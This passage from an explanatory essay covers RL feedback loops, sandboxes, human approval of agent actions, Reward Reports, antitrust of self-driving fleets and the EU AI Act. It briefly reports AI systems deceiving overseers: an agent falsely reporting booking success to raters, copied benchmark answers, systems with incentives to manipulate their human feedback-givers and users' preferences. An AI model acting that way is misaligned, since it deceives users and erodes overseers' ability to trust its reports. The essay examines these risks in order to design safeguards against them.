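Shortening the horizon removes the advantage that planning gives video B, but Gilbert and colleagues note that the short horizons of existing recommenders limit their ability to tell content that people value from content that merely engages them. Shortening the horizon also doesn't stop a system from exploiting people immediately. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the therapy conversations lasted a single reply. Training over as many as ten steps didn't make the chatbots noticeably worse than training over one or two, though the researchers attributed this to unstable training.

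Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of an environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from its own earlier actions. This reduced unwanted cooperation in the game nearly to the ordinary level, except in some small populations. It did not work well in the simulated news recommender.

A designer could instead penalize the change itself, as Carroll and co-authors proposed for recommenders in 2021. In the two-video example, any penalty above 3 minutes on B makes A the better choice. To set the penalty, the designer must estimate what the user would have wanted without the recommendation, and the bedtime campaign shows how hard that is even with a randomized experiment. The penalty would also apply to the chess course. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences and rewarding it for keeping them fixed. They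 usually prefer removing the incentive, because people also change their minds for good reasons, such as a sound argument.

Developers can run agents that act through software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions have no outside effects. As the copied benchmark answers show, the sandbox has to restrict what an agent can read as well as what it can change. A sandbox also leaves out the real user, whom Cursor considers the hardest part of the environment to simulate. Good behavior in a sandbox is therefore weaker evidence when the agent will work with people.

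Once an agent leaves the sandbox, a person can approve its irreversible actions before they happen. This is more practical for software than for a car in traffic, because an email or a software release can usually wait a few minutes. Someone still has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, while a harmless-looking change to a shared program may spread to thousands of computers before anyone can withdraw it. If too many actions need approval, the person may start approving requests without reading them.

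The person who approves the agent's actions is also part of its environment. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system trained on human feedback may have an incentive to influence the human who gives it. In the booking experiment, the simulated users gave good ratings to false reports of success because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. An approval request that shows the exact command and its result so far, instead of the agent's summary, would prevent that kind of deception.

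## Oversight through competition law and Reward Reports

A person can approve an agent's commands one at a time, but not the thousands of small choices a fleet of self-driving cars makes each minute. The combined effect of those choices on a city may take years to appear. Gilbert and colleagues want competition law to address that effect, and their argument starts with a design decision that looks purely technical.

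### From a pruned sensor to a captured city

*Pruning information* means leaving some states or actions out of what a system can observe or do. Designers do it because a smaller problem is easier to learn. In the white paper's main example, a self-driving car at a four-way stop considers only its distance from other vehicles and ignores pedestrians' gaze, drivers' hand gestures and honking horns. Tesla pruned information when it decided to run its Autopilot software on cameras alone, while Waymo combined cameras with radar and laser sensors. Gilbert and colleagues object that Tesla did not document how the change affected things like following distance, so outsiders could not judge it. They don't argue that the decision itself was wrong.

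A hypothetical pedestrian crossing shows how pruning can put pressure on the people around a system. Suppose 30% of the pedestrians standing at a curb intend to cross. The car loses 4 points if it waits. If it drives on, it loses nothing when the pedestrian stays put and 20 points when she steps out. A car that can't read her gaze has to treat every pedestrian alike. It would lose 6 points on average by driving on, so it always waits and loses 4. A car that could read her intentions perfectly would wait only for the 30% who intend to cross, and would lose 1.2 points on average.

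Now suppose the city puts up railings and introduces fines, and only 10% of pedestrians still try to cross there. The car without gaze detection now does best by always driving on, so it no longer waits for the pedestrians who still cross. Its average cost falls from 4 to 2 points. The operator gains from the change in pedestrians' behavior without improving the car. It also has less reason to add gaze detection, which would now save 1.6 points per encounter, down from 2.8.

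While self-driving cars are rare, people can adjust to them or complain. Gilbert and colleagues worry about a fleet that covers a whole city, where its sensors would become "the primary interface for the domain itself". Public agencies would then have a reason to redesign the roads to suit the fleet. Gilbert and colleagues call this *regulatory capture*. Economists usually use the term for an agency that has come to serve the industry it oversees, often after years of lobbying. Here the agency loses control of the roads to the firm whose fleet uses them, and the firm may not need to lobby. Some in the industry have openly asked for such help. The white paper quotes Andrew Ng, a board member of the self-driving company Drive.ai, who suggested working with the government to ask people to be "lawful and considerate" instead of building AI that could handle someone on a pogo stick.

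The paper identifies two kinds of market power in this situation, *monopoly* (a dominant seller) and *monopsony* (a dominant buyer). As the main supplier of road services, the fleet's operator could decide whether good driving means saving fuel, saving time or only avoiding collisions. It could also wear out the roads its routing software prefers and leave the public to pay for repairs. The operator is also, in effect, the dominant buyer of work by the regulators, manufacturers and city departments that have to support its choice of sensors. The paper compares this situation to the history of jaywalking, in which pedestrians came to be seen as an obstacle to cars and largely gave up control of the street.

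The monopsony label fits poorly because a monopsonist harms its suppliers by paying them too little, and the fleet's operator may not be paying the city anything. If the city repaints its crossings for the fleet at public expense, the arrangement is closer to a subsidy.

### What antitrust would require of the fleet

Gilbert and colleagues match control feedback to antitrust law because both concern the power to shape an environment. RL designers want an agent that can reliably change the state of its environment, and antitrust authorities worry when a firm has that kind of power over a market. The paper matches behavioral feedback to liability law and exogenous feedback to administrative law. It proposes several legal standards, which would impose different requirements on the fleet.

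Under the *rule of reason*, a court weighs a practice's harm to competition against its benefits instead of banning it outright. In US practice, even if the firm shows a benefit, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive practice would also have achieved it. For the fleet, a court could ask whether a car that recognized gestures would have been about as safe and as cheap. Gilbert and colleagues want firms to record the alternative states, actions and rewards they considered, which would let a court compare those alternatives with the chosen design. But firms would also have a reason to keep thin records, because a plaintiff could use a list of rejected designs as evidence.

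*Common carriage* is the duty of businesses such as railroads to serve all customers on fair terms. The white paper would apply it to a fleet once the fleet's service area passed some threshold, and a third party would then set or oversee the fleet's performance targets. This would help a passenger in a neighborhood that the fleet avoids, but it would do less for the pedestrian at the four-way stop, who isn't a customer.

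*Infrastructural regulation* fits her case better. It would place a firewall or public interface between the company's service and access to the road. Outside regulators could inspect the cars' sensory inputs and confirm that they didn't exclude anyone who uses the road. The company might also have to follow open technical standards. Such regulation governs what a system must be able to observe, so it addresses pruning directly. But it resembles public utility regulation more than an ordinary antitrust case, and a city could impose it on a small fleet as easily as on a dominant one.

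### Control without market power

The match between control feedback and antitrust depends on two meanings of "control", one over an environment and one over a market. A thermostat controls a room's temperature almost completely but has no market power, and a firm can dominate a market using a printed price list, with no automated loop. Control over an environment can lead to control over a market, but the white paper's case for this rests on a hypothetical city. In an earlier Interconnects post, Lambert was less worried about transportation, which he rated safe on existing regulation because cars already have many rules to follow. The white paper is more cautious, and argues that traffic rules are incomplete and that people amend them on the spot.

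Unsafe actions don't require market power either, and competition law doesn't help when there is none. On Interstate 24, the software fault that set the cruise control to 59 mph at a full stop occurred in a trial group of five cars.

More competition might not help the pedestrian. If ten rival fleets all ignore gestures, she is no better off than she was with one. She also can't punish a bad design by switching to a competitor, because she isn't a customer. This matters in the United States, where courts have for decades judged mergers mainly by their effect on prices and quality for consumers. Gilbert and colleagues know this, and point to the "New Brandeis" school of antitrust, which wants a broader test. Until courts adopt one, a safety regulator could instead require cars to yield to pedestrians.

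Antitrust is more useful where people have no practical alternative to a system and the operator benefits from changing their behavior. An authority would need a way to measure how much the operator can change that behavior.

### Measuring the power to steer

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed such a measure in *Performative Power* (2022). It asks how far a firm could move a population by changing its algorithm:

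$$P = \sup_{f \in F} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{dist}(z(u),\, z_f(u))\big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of people affected and $F$ is the set of changes the firm could make. The data $z(u)$ describe person $u$ currently, and $z_f(u)$ describes the same person if the firm makes change $f$. For each change, the formula averages the distance between $z(u)$ and $z_f(u)$ over everyone in $U$, then takes the largest of these averages.

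An authority can use this measure without defining a market, which helps when a service is free and its competitors are hard to identify. Hardt and his co-authors also connect the measure to steering. A firm with little performative power can do no better than optimize for people as they are, while a firm with a lot of it can profit from changing them. In their theoretical model, monopoly maximizes this power, personalization raises it, and competition and outside options reduce it.

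A researcher can estimate part of $P$ for a recommender by randomly changing what people see and measuring what they do. The result is a lower bound, because the firm may have stronger options that nobody tested. A city would find it harder to run such an experiment on its roads.

The average also doesn't show who bears the change. Suppose one routing policy adds a minute to the daily walks of 60,000 people in a city of 100,000, and another adds an hour for 1,000 wheelchair users. Both raise the average by 0.6 minutes, but if the authority counts only wheelchair users, the second policy scores 60. The result depends heavily on the choice of $U$. The measure also doesn't indicate whether a change is harmful, and a lone car with faulty brakes would have almost no power by this measure.

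### What a Reward Report records

All the legal standards depend on knowing what the designers chose, which a Reward Report is meant to record. Model cards and datasheets describe a trained model or a dataset, usually once. A Reward Report describes what a deployed system optimizes, and its owner is supposed to keep updating it. Gilbert and colleagues divide the report into six parts.

| Part | What it covers | Entries most relevant to control feedback |
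|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and whom to contact | The dates on which this reward is in use |
| Optimization intent | What the system is for | Planning horizon, oversight metrics, known failures |
| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects | Agency roles it takes over, ways to contest its actions |
| Implementation | How it works | States, observations and actions; dynamics left out |
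| Evaluation | How the designers tested it | Behavior under alternative specifications |
| System maintenance | How the owner will review it | Update triggers, changelog |

Oversight metrics are quantities that the owner monitors but does not include in the reward, because a system trained to raise its reward may do worse on whatever the reward leaves out. An update trigger is an event, such as a crash or a metric crossing a safety threshold, that forces a review between scheduled ones. The changelog records what the owner changed and why.

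The template is weaker on rejected alternatives. It has separate entries for why the designers didn't use a hand-written policy, whether they tried other algorithms, and how the system behaved under other specifications. It has no entry for listing the sensors and signals they decided to leave out, even though the antitrust argument begins with such pruning.

### A traffic controller with an invented history

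The companion paper's fullest example of a changing system is a report on a hypothetical deployment of Project Flow, a real research platform for using RL to control traffic. In the report, California's transportation department, Caltrans, uses an RL controller to smooth traffic at an exit from State Route 24 in the Oakland area. The controller sends lane and acceleration recommendations to subscribed automated cars. It observes each car's lane and speed, and the speeds and time gaps of the vehicles ahead and behind.

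The reward at time $t$ is

$$r(t) = v^* - |v(t) - v^*| - 0.1 \sum_i \max(0,\, 1 - h_i(t)),$$

where $v(t)$ is the overall speed of traffic and $v^*$ the desired speed, 25 m/s. The last term penalizes any subscribed car $i$ whose gap $h_i$ to the vehicle ahead is shorter than one second. If traffic moves at 20 m/s and ten cars each follow at 0.6 seconds, the reward is 25 − 5 − 0.4, or 19.6.

The invented deployment starts on January 1, 2021, and Caltrans and the cities of Oakland and Berkeley review it about every six weeks. By February the controller is doing worse on the road than in simulation. The engineers consider adjusting the simulated human drivers but find that these match the traffic data from 2019. They decide that the simulated stretch of road is too short for realistic stop-and-go waves to form, so they lengthen it from 500 to 800 meters. This documents the design choice well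 because it includes the problem, the rejected remedy and the reason.

In April, Caltrans reports that the controller is "throttling" its behavior around diesel vehicles. The agencies add the flow of diesel vehicles to the oversight metrics but don't change the controller, since accidents and drivers' complaints haven't risen. In May, they note that both diesel traffic and diesel congestion at the exit have fallen significantly, and again make no changes. In June, residents of neighboring Emeryville complain about noise and pollution from diesel vehicles driving through their streets. An emergency meeting sets up a task force, but the report ends without a fix.

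Gilbert and colleagues don't explain the throttling, but the specification could account for it. The controller doesn't observe a vehicle's type, and the reward doesn't depend on who is delayed. If overall speed means average speed, 95 cars at 24 m/s and 5 trucks at 10 m/s average 23.3 m/s, which scores slightly higher than 100 vehicles at 23 m/s.

The changelog let Caltrans trace the complaints back to a problem it had recorded ten weeks earlier, but it hadn't made anyone act in the meantime. The agencies had a metric for diesel traffic but no threshold at which they had to respond, and a fall in congestion at the exit could easily be mistaken for success. Emeryville, where the harm occurred, was not included in the regular reviews. Antitrust law would not have helped, because the operator was a public agency with no competitors to exclude.

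The example also shows that somebody has to check these documents. It describes a simulation run as one hour long in steps of 0.2 seconds, "giving 1800 steps", but an hour contains 18,000 such steps, and 1,800 would last only six minutes. A regulator examining the horizon would need to know which figure was right.

### A recommender that can't see its own effects

The MovieLens report is based on the real history of a film recommender that the University of Minnesota has run since 1997. The system ranks films by a score that weights the user's predicted rating at 90% and popularity at 10%, where popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. It converts both quantities to a scale from 0 to 1.

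The popularity term allows a small feedback loop. A film with a predicted-rating rank of 0.80 and a popularity rank of 0.20 scores 0.74. If the site shows it to more people and their ratings raise its popularity rank to 1, its score rises to 0.82 and it overtakes a film with ranks of 0.85 and 0.40, which scores 0.805.

MovieLens looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't plan for this. According to the report, its data are too coarse to detect the effects of its recommendations. Each record shows when a user entered a rating, not when they watched the film, and people often enter ratings in batches. The report nonetheless attributes changes in taste mainly to outside causes and states that nobody has observed unexpected behavior. If the data couldn't have revealed the effect, they give little support to either statement. A better test would be to remove the popularity term for a random group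 of users and compare the films they later rate with those other users rate.

Recording what the owner didn't measure is still useful, because readers then know what not to conclude, but a Reward Report can't supply the missing measurement.

### Who has used Reward Reports

There is little sign of adoption outside the project. In June 2022 the project held a half-day workshop at a conference on reinforcement learning and decision making. The plan, according to Reward Reports' *Building Accountable and Transparent RL* (2022), was for participants to try out the format and produce a set of examples and a list of improvements. Lambert later wrote a unit on the subject, *Brief introduction to RL documentation*, for a Hugging Face online course. On the project's website, Gilbert and colleagues name no company or public agency that uses the format. They advertise for interns to help write reports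 and acknowledge that "many questions remain" about where the framework applies.

The companion paper's authors, rather than the systems' owners, wrote its example Reward Reports. Meta's team helped with the report on BlenderBot 3, but it still has many gaps. The entry on how the system measures its rewards and observations is blank. Meta had not said publicly how often it would retrain the chatbot or what would trigger a review, so the authors could only guess that a major scandal might trigger one.

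In the course unit, Lambert argues that private companies are largely unregulated, which leaves the public to write the documentation. A court applying the rule of reason would most want to see the designs that a system's engineers rejected in private, but volunteers can only describe what the system does.

### What the law asks now

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. Under the 2024 text, this requirement was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2, 2027 at the latest, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated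 products.

An output that influences later inputs is control feedback, but the provision covers it only if the system also keeps learning. The controller on Interstate 24 probably had fixed weights. If so, this clause would not cover it, although the article's general robustness requirement would still apply if the controller counted as high-risk. The Act also leaves road vehicles mostly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 would not apply directly to a self-driving fleet. It could apply to something like the Caltrans controller, because the high-risk list includes safety components used in managing road traffic.

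The Act's documentation rules come closer to a Reward Report. Developers of high-risk systems must record what the system is designed to optimize, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and relevant changes to the system over its lifetime. They must keep this file available to the authorities but don't have to publish it, so residents of a town like Emeryville could not look up why trucks had appeared on their street.

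A proposed antitrust settlement in the United States would restrict the data used by an algorithm that recommends rents. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that its software helped competing landlords align their rents by drawing on their private data. The software recommends rents, landlords act on them, and the resulting leases can inform later recommendations, although neither side describes this as control feedback. Under the settlement, proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' nonpublic data to generate recommendations, and any nonpublic data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

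This remedy deliberately limits the information available to RealPage's software, which had access to too much data about competing landlords. The fleet at the four-way stop, by contrast, needs more information about the people around it. An order to stop using data is also easier to write than an order to detect pedestrians, which would have to specify what the cars must recognize and how reliably.
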